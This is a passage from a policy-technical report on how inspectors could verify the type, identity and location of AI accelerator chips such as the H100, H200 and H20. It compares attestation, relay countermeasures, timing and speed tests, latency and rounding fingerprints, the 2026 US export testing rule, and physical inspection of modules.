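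How much an inspector can trust a chip's signature depends partly on which government has power over the chip's maker. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips and that most of them are in countries allied with the United States. A Chinese inspector in America who doubts NVIDIA's sales records has the same reason to doubt its certificates, since the American government could order the company to issue false ones. An American inspector at a Chinese data center full of NVIDIA chips has much less reason to worry, because the Chinese government has no such power over NVIDIA.

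NVIDIA also signs the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. A company ordered to do so could approve a special version of the firmware, and the verifier would accept it.

The best response is to have makers deposit certificates as well as sales lists. When an agreement begins, an international body could collect the device certificate of every declared chip, and then those of new chips as they leave the factory. If a host later produced a chip with a valid certificate that was missing from the collection, inspectors would want to know why. They could also accept only reference values that the maker had deposited in advance. NVIDIA already gives the public access to its attestation certificates through a website, so part of the system exists.

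Deposits don't stop a maker from inventing nonexistent chips before the agreement starts. To guard against this, the inspecting side needs evidence from outside the chain. It could physically examine a chip and then sign its own statement that the key belongs to that chip. NVIDIA (2026) doesn't support third-party certificates for the security chips that sit beside its accelerators on some boards, but the inspecting side can keep its statements in its own files. The maker's signature would then supplement the inspectors' evidence.

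### Approved firmware with flaws

A match with the reference values shows that the firmware is NVIDIA's. The firmware could still contain a mistake that a host can use.

Gu and colleagues tested one of the H100's protections by acting as a hostile administrator. Their program read every control address that the chip exposes to the server, about 4.2 million. In normal mode, 7.94 percent of the addresses returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 addresses (0.02 percent) did, so the protection hides nearly everything. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its control addresses do, and the researchers called on the company to explain why these 1,042 remain open.

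They also traced six routes by which data moves between the main processor and the accelerator, found that some carried unencrypted information about commands, and reported their findings to NVIDIA. The work shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in approved firmware after it has shipped, and a chip's attestation report does not change when they do. None of this shows that a host can forge the report.

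Prompt updates are the usual remedy. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, says attestation already provides proof that a chip has the latest security updates. An agreement could set a minimum firmware version and raise it whenever someone finds a serious flaw, with a grace period for hosts to update. Inspectors would have to treat reports from before the update with more suspicion. The agreement could also let experts from both sides review the source code under controlled conditions, which would help with flaws nobody has announced, although reviewers might still miss some.

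### The rest of the tray

The H100's report covers the accelerator and the software that controls it. An inspector may also care about the firmware on the main board and the network cards, which determine how many accelerators can work together.

Many of these parts can sign their own reports. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the certificate chain of BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. The certificates contain two measurements, one covering the hardware configuration and the first firmware to run, and the other covering the firmware in use. Main processors from Intel and AMD also support attestation, and Intel offers a service that combines evidence from its processor and an NVIDIA accelerator into one result.

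An inspector can tell from these reports alone that several genuine parts exist, but not whether they are in the same server. One optional entry in NVIDIA's results helps by identifying the connections between an accelerator and the switch chips that link it to its neighbours. Cables, cooling plates and any circuits added to the board have no keys, so the inspector has to look for these parts.

### Opening the package

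Gu and colleagues exclude attacks in which someone opens the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside. Modern packages have many dense layers, and cutting into one is likely to destroy the silicon. Excluding these attacks is sensible for a cloud customer, whose provider has little reason to ruin expensive chips, but it suits an arms-control agreement poorly, because the host might be a state that can afford to ruin hundreds of chips while learning how to open one intact.

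*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts adversaries by how much they would spend and how much they mind being caught. Hard cases of treaty verification fall in the top class, where the attacker will spend heavily and doesn't mind being caught, and the institute thinks these call for "provably secure" hardware or software. No one has shown that the H100 meets that standard. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attack by well-resourced states as an open problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that adversaries with physical access might be able to extract the keys stored on chips. A host with a chip's key could make another device produce valid signatures as that chip.

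Each chip has a different key, so a host that extracts one key gains only one identity. If inspectors choose chips at random from ten thousand, the host needs thousands of extracted keys to be fairly safe from detection, and each attempt may destroy a chip. Opening a package should also leave traces that a physical examination can find. These protections would weaken if someone discovered a cheap extraction method that worked on every chip and left no mark. Inspectors would then need other evidence, such as a physical fingerprint, before treating a signature as proof of identity.

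### An answer from another building

A host can also defeat attestation without breaking the chip's security. Suppose it has moved unit 0417 to a secret site and put a substitute in the tray. When the inspector sends a nonce, the host's software forwards it over a network to the real unit 0417, which signs a report. The software then returns that report to the inspector. The certificates, nonce and measurements are all correct because a genuine H100 has just signed the report.

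This is a relay. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols (2015)* traces the idea to a puzzle by the mathematician John Conway, in which a little girl who doesn't know how to play chess plays two grandmasters at once by correspondence. She copies each one's moves to the other, so she is sure to win one game or draw both.

*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping (2019)* describes research that separates existence checking, which establishes that a genuine device is answering, from residence checking, which establishes that this device is inside the machine in front of you. Ordinary attestation is designed to do only the first, since cloud customers are usually far from the chips they rent.

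A relay still costs the host money, because every key on the inspectors' list needs its own genuine chip, switched on and reachable over a network. A host that wants to present a thousand H200s as H20s has to own a thousand real H20s. But a host that has diverted its chips to a secret site already has the genuine chips it needs. In a scheme like the one alleged in the Super Micro case, dummy servers could not have answered a challenge on their own, but they might have done so through a hidden link to the real servers.

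### Isolating the tray

The most direct countermeasure is for the inspector to disconnect the tray from every network, send the nonce through their own cable, and collect the report the same way. The tray doesn't need to reach NVIDIA's services during the test, because the inspector can take the signed report away and check it against the revocation list and reference values afterwards.

Unplugging the network cables may not be enough, because a concealed radio or signals on the power cable could still carry a nonce and a report, which are both small. Inspectors could test selected trays in a shielded enclosure with a separate power supply. Testing this way is slow, but sampling keeps the number of trays small.

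A tray usually holds several accelerators, and a genuine one could respond to a challenge meant for a substitute beside it. Inspectors can challenge all of them at once and check that each responds with a different key from the declared list. They can also remove one module, repeat the challenge, and check that the missing key is the one that belongs to that module. Neither test detects a small hidden device that holds an extracted key, so inspectors also have to look inside the tray.

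*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, treats this kind of physical control as a prerequisite. It calls for guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that devices are correctly wired and installed, but not for deep inspection of the silicon. Aarne would link attestation to tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. Together, these proposals suggest that inspectors could isolate a tray once to tie its keys to its modules, then rely on cameras and seals to show that nobody has swapped the modules.

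### Timing the answer

The other countermeasure is to measure how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the real chip is a distance *d* away, the nonce has to travel there and the report has to travel back, so the relay adds

2*d* ÷ 200,000 km/s

If the chip is 100 kilometres away, the signal travels 200 kilometres there and back at 200,000 kilometres per second, which adds one millisecond to the response time. A timer can easily measure a millisecond, but the inspector measures the travel time and the signing time together, so the delay is detectable only if the signing time varies by less than a millisecond.

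Published measurements suggest that it varies by far more. *EnclaveX (2026)*, whose test was the closest to an inspection, timed 100 attestations of an H200 together with the server's main processor. They took 1.161 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. That covers the entire procedure, including collecting the evidence and checking it on the same machine, so the signature alone should take less time and vary less. *TPM-Attest (2026)* timed the security module of a PC, which took 2.10 seconds to produce a signed report, with a standard deviation of 110 milliseconds. Some of that time is preparation too. The modules tested in *Proof of Cloud (2025)* took about 150 milliseconds less to sign a short message than to produce a full report.

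Dedicated hardware does much better. *TNIC (2025)* describes a network card that authenticates each message in roughly 23 microseconds. In the same tests, protected areas of ordinary processors were less steady, and their delays jumped to 200–500 microseconds. The card uses a shared secret, which is faster than a public-key signature but less suitable for an inspector.

| What was timed | Spread | Distance at which a relay adds as much |
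|---|---|---|
| PC security module, signed report (*TPM-Attest*) | 110 ms | 11,000 km |
| H200 and main processor, entire attestation (*EnclaveX*) | 31 ms | 3,100 km |
| Protected area of a processor, one message (*TNIC*) | 0.2 to 0.5 ms, at worst | 20 to 50 km |

Based on the H200 figures, timing a single answer could not reveal a relay to a chip 100 or even 1,000 kilometres away.

Averaging repeated attestations reduces random variation, but an inspector would need nearly 9,000 of them to detect a shift of one millisecond against a spread of 31, which takes almost three hours for one chip. The more serious difficulty is that the inspector has to know what the average should be. A host could pair the distant chip with a faster main processor to make up the lost millisecond in the steps before and after the signature, and averaging would not reveal this.

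A host can delay an answer but cannot send it faster than light, so only a quick answer proves that the chip is near. A total of 1.161 seconds does not narrow down the chip's location, because a signal could travel 116,000 kilometres through fibre and back in that time, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. If the answer takes 23 microseconds, the signing device can be at most 2.3 kilometres away by fibre, or about 3.5 kilometres by radio.

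A chip would need special circuits to do better. Payment cards and their readers already use distance bounding protocols, in which a device returns very short replies with almost no computation. *simTPM (2019)* tried the idea on a mobile device and considered a limit of 721 microseconds, which a device that replied instantly could meet from 72 kilometres away. According to *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem (2020)*, proper distance bounding tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds, and the signing times of existing security hardware vary too much for it. Distance bounding would also require a precise clock and a radio securely wired to the part that holds the key. A maker could add these to future accelerators, but not to those already installed. Even then, the inspector would learn only that some genuine chip is within range, not which of the dozens in a rack it is.

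Timing is more useful between inspections, for checking which country a chip is in. IAPS proposes that servers in known places send challenges to chips over the internet and use the delay to calculate each chip's maximum distance. It estimates that such a scheme would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. Internet routes make the distances rough. The average round trip from Seoul takes about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 to Bratislava, which is nine times farther away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports (2026)* suggests that makers could add the function through a firmware update. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

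Isolating the tray is the better test for an inspector who is already at the rack, because it doesn't require knowing how long an H100 takes to sign.

### Chips from other makers

Like the H100, NVIDIA's newer B200 supplies attestation reports. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They assumed the chip was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes. They found that confidential mode restricts the chip's fine-grained timers, so an inspector who wants precise timings would have to take them from outside the chip.

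What the other large makers offer an inspector is much less clear. AMD's best-documented attestation is for its main processors, and Gu and colleagues ran their H100 in a server with AMD processors that support it. They also describe SEV-TIO, an AMD technology that lets a protected program on the main processor check the identity and firmware of an attached device before trusting it. Such a program can receive a signed report from an accelerator, but this doesn't show that AMD's own Instinct accelerators can produce one as complete as the H100's.

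*Silicon-Level Sovereignty (2026)* discusses hardware security in AI accelerators in general, including Google's TPUs. To check a TPU's report about itself, an inspector would need the certificate chain, the list of what each report measures, and the reference values. An inspector would need the same documents for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Until the makers supply them and outsiders have tested the chips as Gu and colleagues tested the H100, inspectors should treat reports from these chips as unsigned readouts.

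Even good documentation would not solve the problem of the master key, which is worse for some of these chips than for NVIDIA's. Google runs many of its TPUs in its own data centers, so it would be both host and maker, signing the certificates used to check its own declaration. An American inspector checking Huawei's chips in a Chinese data center would be in the same position as a Chinese inspector checking NVIDIA's chips in America. In both cases, the inspecting side would have to record the keys itself and tie them to chips it had examined.

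## Testing how a chip behaves

An inspector who doubts what a chip reports about itself can run tasks on it and measure the results. The host can change the chip name it displays, but it can't make the chip calculate faster than its circuits allow. These tests don't depend on the maker's keys, so they are also useful for chips whose makers publish little about attestation, such as Huawei's Ascend.

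### Speed and capacity

Matrix multiplication is a natural test because it makes up most of the computation in AI training. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows each takes about 2*n*³ operations, or about 70 trillion for matrices with 32,768 rows. At the published speeds, an H100 SXM5 would finish in 0.07 seconds and an H20 in 0.48. A thousand multiplications would take the H100 71 seconds and the H20 almost eight minutes, a difference the inspector could measure with an ordinary watch.

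The server generates the matrices from a fresh random number that the inspector brings, so the host can't prepare the answers. For matrices of this size, the inspector can check the server's product with about one eleven-thousandth of the work of the multiplication. The inspector multiplies the product by a random column of numbers, then multiplies the second original matrix by the same column and the first matrix by the result. If the product is correct, the two final columns agree apart from rounding. The inspector must keep the random column secret until the server has committed to its product, because a server that knew the column could pass the check without doing the full multiplication.

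Each chip must complete its test without help from other chips. The inspector therefore isolates the tray, as for attestation, and tests all its accelerators at once so that none is free to do another's work.

To measure memory size, the inspector fills the memory with unpredictable data and asks for values from randomly chosen places. A chip with too little memory could store the excess in the server's main memory, but the connection to it is much slower, so the inspector would notice the delay. To measure bandwidth, the inspector divides the amount of data read by the time taken. The time alone can't distinguish an H100 (80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second) from an H20 (96 gigabytes at 4.0), because both take about 24 milliseconds to read their whole memory.

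Real programs rarely reach the published peak speed, so the inspecting side should run the same test on a reference sample and compare the results. An H20 in place of an H100 would be obvious even with a generous tolerance. The PCIe version of the H100 is about three quarters as fast as the SXM5 version, so telling them apart requires more careful measurement.

The shortcut that skips zeros can also make speed comparisons misleading. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) reports that the H200 has 13 times the H20's performance, at 3,958 TFLOPS against 296. Both figures appear to be for 8-bit arithmetic, but only the H200's includes the shortcut. A declaration should therefore state the number format and whether the speed includes the shortcut.

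### Why a slow result proves little

A speed test gives a lower limit on what the hardware can do. A chip that reaches 900 TFLOPS in an isolated tray can't be an H20, and a dummy can't produce an answer. But a chip that reaches 148 TFLOPS might be an H20, or it might be an H200 running at 15 percent of its speed. Administrators can cap an accelerator's power or clock speed with ordinary settings, often for legitimate reasons such as poor cooling.

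The test therefore works well against a host that overstates its chips. If a declared H100 runs slowly, the inspector should check the settings and cooling and repeat the test before alleging a substitution. The host then has to show that the chip can reach the declared speed. If a declared H20 runs at the speed of an H20, the inspector learns little about whether the host is understating its chips.

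A partial exception occurs when the weaker model is better at something. The table shows, from published specifications, which measurements would fall short if the host had installed a model other than the one it declared.

| Declared | Installed | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM5 | H20 | arithmetic, at 148 TFLOPS instead of about 990 |
| H200 | H100 SXM5 | memory, at 80 GB instead of 141, and bandwidth, at 3.35 TB/s instead of 4.8 |
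| H20 | H100 SXM5 | memory, at 80 GB instead of 96, and bandwidth, at 3.35 TB/s instead of 4.0 |
| H100 SXM5 | H200 | nothing |
| H20 | H200 | nothing among arithmetic, memory and bandwidth |

A host could slow an H100 to the arithmetic speed of an H20, but it couldn't make up the H100's 16-gigabyte shortfall in memory. The shortfall is much smaller for the 94-gigabyte version of the H100. The H200 exceeds the H20 in arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, so a host could more easily pass it off as an H20.

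Measuring on-chip cache might expose even an H200 presented as an H20. The H20 reportedly has 60 megabytes, while the H200 is usually listed with 50. An inspector can measure cache size by reading larger and larger blocks of data and noting when access slows down, which should happen at a smaller block size on an H200. The H20 figure comes from the trade press, so the inspecting side would first have to try this test on reference samples of both models.

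Inspectors can also make it harder for the host to slow a chip down by supplying the driver, removing power caps, providing good cooling, and using attestation to check that the chip runs approved firmware. The highest speed they then measure is better evidence of the chip's real limit, but only if the firmware and the hardware are what they appear to be.

### The American testing rule

An American export rule relies on laboratories to confirm that chips do not exceed a performance limit. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips such as the H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including independent testing in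 the United States before each shipment.

The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H200 is below both thresholds, with a total processing performance of about 990 × 16, or 15,840, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

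The laboratory has to confirm that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and bandwidth to other chips are "at or below" the figures in the licence application. It can choose a representative sample from each batch rather than test every chip. It must have its headquarters in the United States, have no financial stake in any party to the sale, and not be controlled by a company based in China. The bureau can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time.

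As explained above, measuring speed alone can't establish that a chip is at or below a figure. The laboratory does have some advantages over an inspector at a data center, because it has the chips on its own premises and can run its own software on them. The rule covers only models already on sale in the United States, so the laboratory can also get reference samples from other sources. The exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. The rule doesn't prescribe a test method, so its value depends on whether laboratories look for hidden capacity or just run a standard speed test.

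The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule's description of the laboratory's task mentions technical capabilities and functions, not security. A certificate under the rule is therefore much stronger evidence about a chip's type than about its integrity.

Sending chips through the United States for testing is expensive. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, expected a 25 percent tariff on foreign-made chips when they entered the country. This affects the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

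Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first deliveries by late August. In November, NVIDIA said that it had stopped these shipments, after selling $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

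No laboratory's name or test results appear to have become public, so it is hard to judge how rigorous the testing has been.

### Mapping delays inside the chip

Speed and memory size are single numbers, and a host may be able to lower them. A chip's internal layout produces a more detailed pattern of delays. Its computing units sit at different distances from each part of the memory, so some reads take slightly longer than others. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) used these delays to help people check what accelerators they are renting.

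Their test program runs on each computing unit in turn while the others wait. It reads from one place in memory, and each read must finish before the next starts, so the program measures the full delay every time. The results form a table with a row for each unit and a column for each region of memory. To look for divisions inside the chip, the researchers chose 64 places spread across most of the memory and bypassed the cache. They then sorted the units into two groups by which regions each could reach fastest.

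The three data center chips they tested came from different generations and gave different results.

| Chip | Units | Division found | Extra delay across the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | none | none |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 clock cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 clock cycles |

The H200's cache has two halves, and a compute unit takes longer to reach the far one. The B200 consists of two dies in one package. A read took 278 cycles within one die and 308 cycles across to the other, a difference of 15.5 nanoseconds.

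These differences are large compared with the noise. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots of its delays. The typical variation for one unit was 0.09 cycles, and every snapshot had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. This is good evidence that heavy use doesn't blur the pattern, but one continuous run on one card doesn't show whether the pattern would survive a year of use or a move to another building.

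An inspector could use the test to catch a V100 declared as an H200. It would probably be less useful for telling apart models that share a die. The H100 SXM5 and the H200, for example, should both show two groups of 66. The H20 would probably have smaller groups, but a host might be able to imitate an H20 by hiding some of a stronger chip's units.

Alpay and Alpay also report that they could tell an RTX 5090 with 170 units from an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. After normalising each unit's delays to remove differences in overall speed, they matched all 358 units to the correct card. Because the cards are different products, the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish one RTX 5090 from another. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for that claim.

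Both cards use NVIDIA's GB202 die, but their delay patterns had a correlation of only 0.62, so two products that share a die design can look different. Because the comparison included only one card of each product, it can't show how much of the difference comes from the product and how much from the individual card.

A host that runs the server could also present an old recording as a new measurement. Alpay and Alpay put the measurements in a certificate that reveals later changes to the data, but the certificate doesn't prove that the numbers came from the chip. An inspector would need to control how the test runs or use a test with a fresh challenge each time.

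### Recognising a chip from its rounding

Different chips can also give slightly different answers to the same calculation, because computers round numbers and the order of the steps affects the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine that adds 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5, rounding to a whole number after each addition. It gets 102 if it starts with the first two numbers, but 101 if it starts with the last two. AI models perform billions of such steps, and different chips and software arrange them differently.

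In work first released in 2024, Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of using these differences. For image models, they searched for pictures on the border between two categories, so that a model might classify the same picture as a frog on one chip and a plane on another. For language models, they asked the model for random words and collected the scores it gave to possible next words. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise each chip from the bit patterns in those scores.

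The second method worked well with white-box access, meaning the tester knew which AI model was running and could run it too. It distinguished an A100 from an A6000 every time. In a harder test, the classifier had to identify one of 18 combinations of chip, number format and software routine. It was right 83.9 percent of the time with 256 requests, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. All the mistakes involved one of the two number formats. In a later test on rented servers with commercial-style software, average accuracy was 99.1 percent across 16 combinations of two chip models and several software settings.

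The classifier was much less accurate on language models it had not seen in training. Its accuracy ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. It was identifying number formats, not chips, so the test doesn't show that anyone can recognise a chip from an unknown model's output.

This weakness matters less in an inspection than in the market for rented AI services. An inspector can bring a known model, fix the software versions and run the same model on reference samples, so white-box access should be available. The inspector also has to fix the number of requests the chip processes together, because Zhang and colleagues found that changing this number changes the scores.

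Shared dies are a more serious problem. Neither method could separate an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, which use the same die, TU102. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the cards' matching feature sets and similar numbers of matrix units. An H100 and an H200 would probably be just as hard to separate by their rounding. It is harder to predict whether an H20 could be separated from them, because software may divide the work differently on a chip with fewer units.

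A determined host might also alter the scores or use one chip to reproduce another's rounding. Reproducing the rounding takes extra computation, so a weak chip passed off as a strong one would have difficulty doing it at the strong chip's speed. A strong chip passed off as a weak one could do the extra computation and still be fast enough. Rounding tests, much like speed tests, are therefore better at detecting a weak chip passed off as a strong one than the reverse, and inspectors should time the chip while they collect its answers.

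Later research has applied a similar idea to AI models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting the models were trained on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. If the method holds up, it could reveal that a developer had used chips it never declared, but it wouldn't show where those chips were. The news report gives no error rate.

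### Telling two H200s apart

An inspector can confirm a unit's identity from its behaviour only if chips of the same model behave differently. They do, because manufacturing variation means that no two dies have wires and transistors of exactly the same speed. Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) are circuits whose response to a challenge depends on these tiny differences. In one common type, two signals race along paths of identical design, and which one arrives first depends on the individual chip.

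Existing accelerators can provide a similar response without a special circuit. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna et al., 2022) showed this with ordinary graphics processors. The researchers' program stalled selected computing units while others drew points on a screen, and the timings revealed differences in speed between units. They were studying how websites could track visitors, so they identified whole computers, not data center chips.

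The best evidence for data center chips comes from Tee and Happel, who tested 24 H200s rented through a cloud service. Their program makes the chip's computing units race to add one to a shared counter, and each unit records the number it finds there. The order of arrival varies from chip to chip, and the numbers recorded over many races serve as the fingerprint. The inspector supplies a random number, called a seed, that determines the delays before each race and which part of each unit participates. A new seed gives a different fingerprint, so the host can't reuse an old one.

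Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They stored eight runs for each chip and seed, and treated the other two as coming from an unknown chip. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy of 98.5 to 100 percent. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an inspector could easily repeat it.

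This is strong evidence that H200s differ measurably, but 24 chips is a small sample. A host with many spare H200s could look for one that resembles the missing unit. If a random H200 had a one percent chance of passing as another, a host with 300 spares would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one match. The 24 chips in the trial form only 276 pairs, too few to rule out a rate of one percent. Inspectors would need a trial with thousands of chips before relying on the method at a large site.

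Tee and Happel acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts, ageing or large changes in temperature. They also can't rule out that a host could predict a chip's response without having the chip. They suggest developing several different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a host that defeats one can't be sure of passing the next.

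### What the first measurement fixes

To use a chip's fingerprint, the inspecting side needs a record to compare it with. The first measurement of the chip, which creates this record, is called enrolment. A later match proves only that the chip is the one the inspecting side enrolled.

If the host replaced unit 0417 before the first inspection, inspectors would enrol the substitute under that number, and its fingerprint would match on every later visit. The fingerprint also doesn't establish the chip's model. If an H200 is recorded as an H20, later matches will confirm only that it is the same chip.

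Enrolment at the factory would catch substitutions between the factory and the data center, but the inspecting side would have to trust the maker or send its own people to watch. Enrolment during the first inspection avoids this problem but can't reveal what happened earlier. It is the only option for chips already in use, and inspectors would need to establish each chip's model and identity by other means before recording its fingerprint.

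Under the American testing rule, chips pass through an independent laboratory before export, but the rule doesn't require the laboratory to record their serial numbers or fingerprints. If it did, an inspector in China could later check whether a particular H200 had passed through the laboratory.

Enrolment seems manageable. If Tee and Happel's method proves reliable, inspectors could record 50 seeds for a chip, with eight runs each, in about 19 minutes, and enrol many chips at once. They should use each seed only once, because the host could record the response, and they must keep the unused seeds secret. If the host replaces a failed chip, inspectors have to enrol the new one, and the host shouldn't be able to use the old record for it. Inspectors should also record the driver and firmware versions, since an update might change the fingerprint. If a chip no longer matches after an update,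 they should restore the old versions and repeat the test before concluding that someone has swapped the chip.

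## Physical examination on site and in the laboratory

A chip can sign a correct report and run at the right speed even if someone has altered the board it sits on. An inspector has to examine the hardware itself to find out whether anyone has replaced the package, added a component or tried to access the device key. The methods range from examining the module with a magnifier to a laboratory procedure that destroys the chip. In the table, the time for electron microscopy comes from a published experiment, and the other times are rough estimates for one module.

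| Examination | What it measures | What it can reveal | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | surfaces, markings and solder | repairs, added parts, false markings | about an hour, mostly for the cooling plate | yes |
| X-ray imaging | how strongly each part absorbs X-rays | hidden solder joints, missing or extra parts | minutes for a flat image, hours for a three-dimensional one | yes |
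| Acoustic microscopy | echoes of ultrasound | gaps between layers | about an hour | usually |
| Infrared imaging | light reflected from the circuits | the overall design of the die | a few hours | usually |
| Electron microscopy | the shape of the circuits | altered circuits | half a day to two days per square millimetre | no |

### Under the cooling plate

With the server open, the inspector can see the edges of each module but not the package. To expose it, a technician shuts down the server, takes out the module, disconnects any cooling lines and undoes the screws that press the cooling plate onto the package. The technician wipes off the paste that carries heat from the chip to the plate. Refitting the plate takes care, because a badly seated plate lets the chip overheat, and uneven pressure can crack the silicon if the package has no lid. The host's technicians should probably do this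 work while the inspector watches, so that nobody can blame the inspector if the chip later fails.

The inspector can find the maker's markings under the thermal paste, on the package or on the bare back of the die. NVIDIA's markings usually give the die design followed by digits for the variant, so they might distinguish an H20 from an H100 even though the silicon looks the same. But markings can be faked like any other label. Sellers of counterfeit parts grind off the old text, coat the surface and print new text. This can leave scratches, an uneven texture or traces of the earlier marking that are visible under magnification, and a solvent may dissolve the coating.

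The electronics industry already has standard tests for counterfeit parts. SAE International's AS6171 standard covers visual inspection, X-ray and acoustic imaging, chemical analysis, electrical tests and opening the package. The buyer chooses how many of these tests to order based on the risk. Inspectors could adopt most of the procedures unchanged. But the standard deals with commercial fraud, such as used chips sold as new. A commercial forger gives up once a convincing fake costs more than it earns, while a state might not. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence that a chip is genuine when it comes from a state than when it comes from a dealer.

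### Solder, memory and added parts

An accelerator's package usually connects to its board through thousands of small solder balls on the package's underside. To replace the package, a technician heats the board until the solder melts, lifts the package off, and solders on another. This process, called rework, often leaves traces that factory soldering doesn't, such as chemical residue, discoloured patches, a slightly warped board, or small components that have shifted.

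The inspector can't see most of the solder balls from the side, but they show up clearly in an X-ray image because solder absorbs X-rays far more strongly than silicon or plastic. Misshapen balls, or balls with unusually many air bubbles, suggest that someone has resoldered the package. An inspector could use portable X-ray equipment at the data center after removing the cooling plate, which would otherwise obscure the image. Portable equipment produces coarser images than laboratory equipment, and people have to keep their distance while it runs.

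The inspector looks for added components by comparing the board with photographs of a reference sample. An extra chip, an unexpected wire or a part in a position that should be empty needs an explanation. Manufacturers revise their boards and change suppliers, so the inspecting side needs a reference sample of each revision, or it will report legitimate changes as suspicious.

Swapped memory is mainly a problem with consumer graphics cards, where the memory chips sit on the board around the package. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage silicon from dead boards and modify cards by hand to give them more memory than NVIDIA's official versions. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer cards for AI work in data centers. An agreement that lists regulated chips by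 model name might miss these cards. The H100's memory is inside the package, out of reach of ordinary soldering equipment, so an inspector should worry more about someone replacing the entire package. The board would keep its serial number but carry a different die.

### Repairs that look like tampering

Signs of rework on an accelerator may mean only that it was repaired. About a dozen small companies in China repair advanced NVIDIA accelerators, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Two firms in Shenzhen said they mostly fix H100s, but also older A100s and other chips. One repairs up to 500 chips a month and tests them in a room that holds 256 servers, and the other can repair up to 200 a month. The first charges the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per chip. The work includes diagnosing faults in the circuit board and memory and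 replacing broken parts.

Industry sources told reporters that an NVIDIA accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 accelerators would have 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a year. The estimate may be high, since some of the sources sell repairs and some of the work is on fans rather than solder. Even so, an inspector who treated every reworked board as evidence of cheating would soon flag more boards than anyone could investigate.

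Rework is also more suspicious in some countries than in others. NVIDIA usually replaces a defective accelerator under a warranty that normally lasts three years, but it can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Owners there are inclined to repair failed chips because no warranty covers them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*. A resoldered package might therefore be routine in a Chinese data center, though it would be odd in an American one full of new H100s. Gamers Nexus met a man in China who considered it no big deal to remove a graphics chip and give it new solder balls.

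Honest repairs can also make the records inaccurate. If a technician moves a good die from a dead board to a working one, the host has one usable accelerator but two board serial numbers. The host should report the move so that inspectors can remove the dead board from the list and record which die is now on the other board. An agreement could require hosts to log every repair and keep the removed parts until the next inspection. A false log would then be harder to maintain, because the host would need a broken part for each entry.

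### Seals and recorded surfaces

After examining a module, inspectors can prepare it so that later tampering leaves evidence. The simplest way is to put a seal across the screws of the cooling plate or over the edge of the tray, so that removing the plate or opening the tray breaks the seal. Each seal needs a unique pattern, or the host could replace a broken seal unnoticed.

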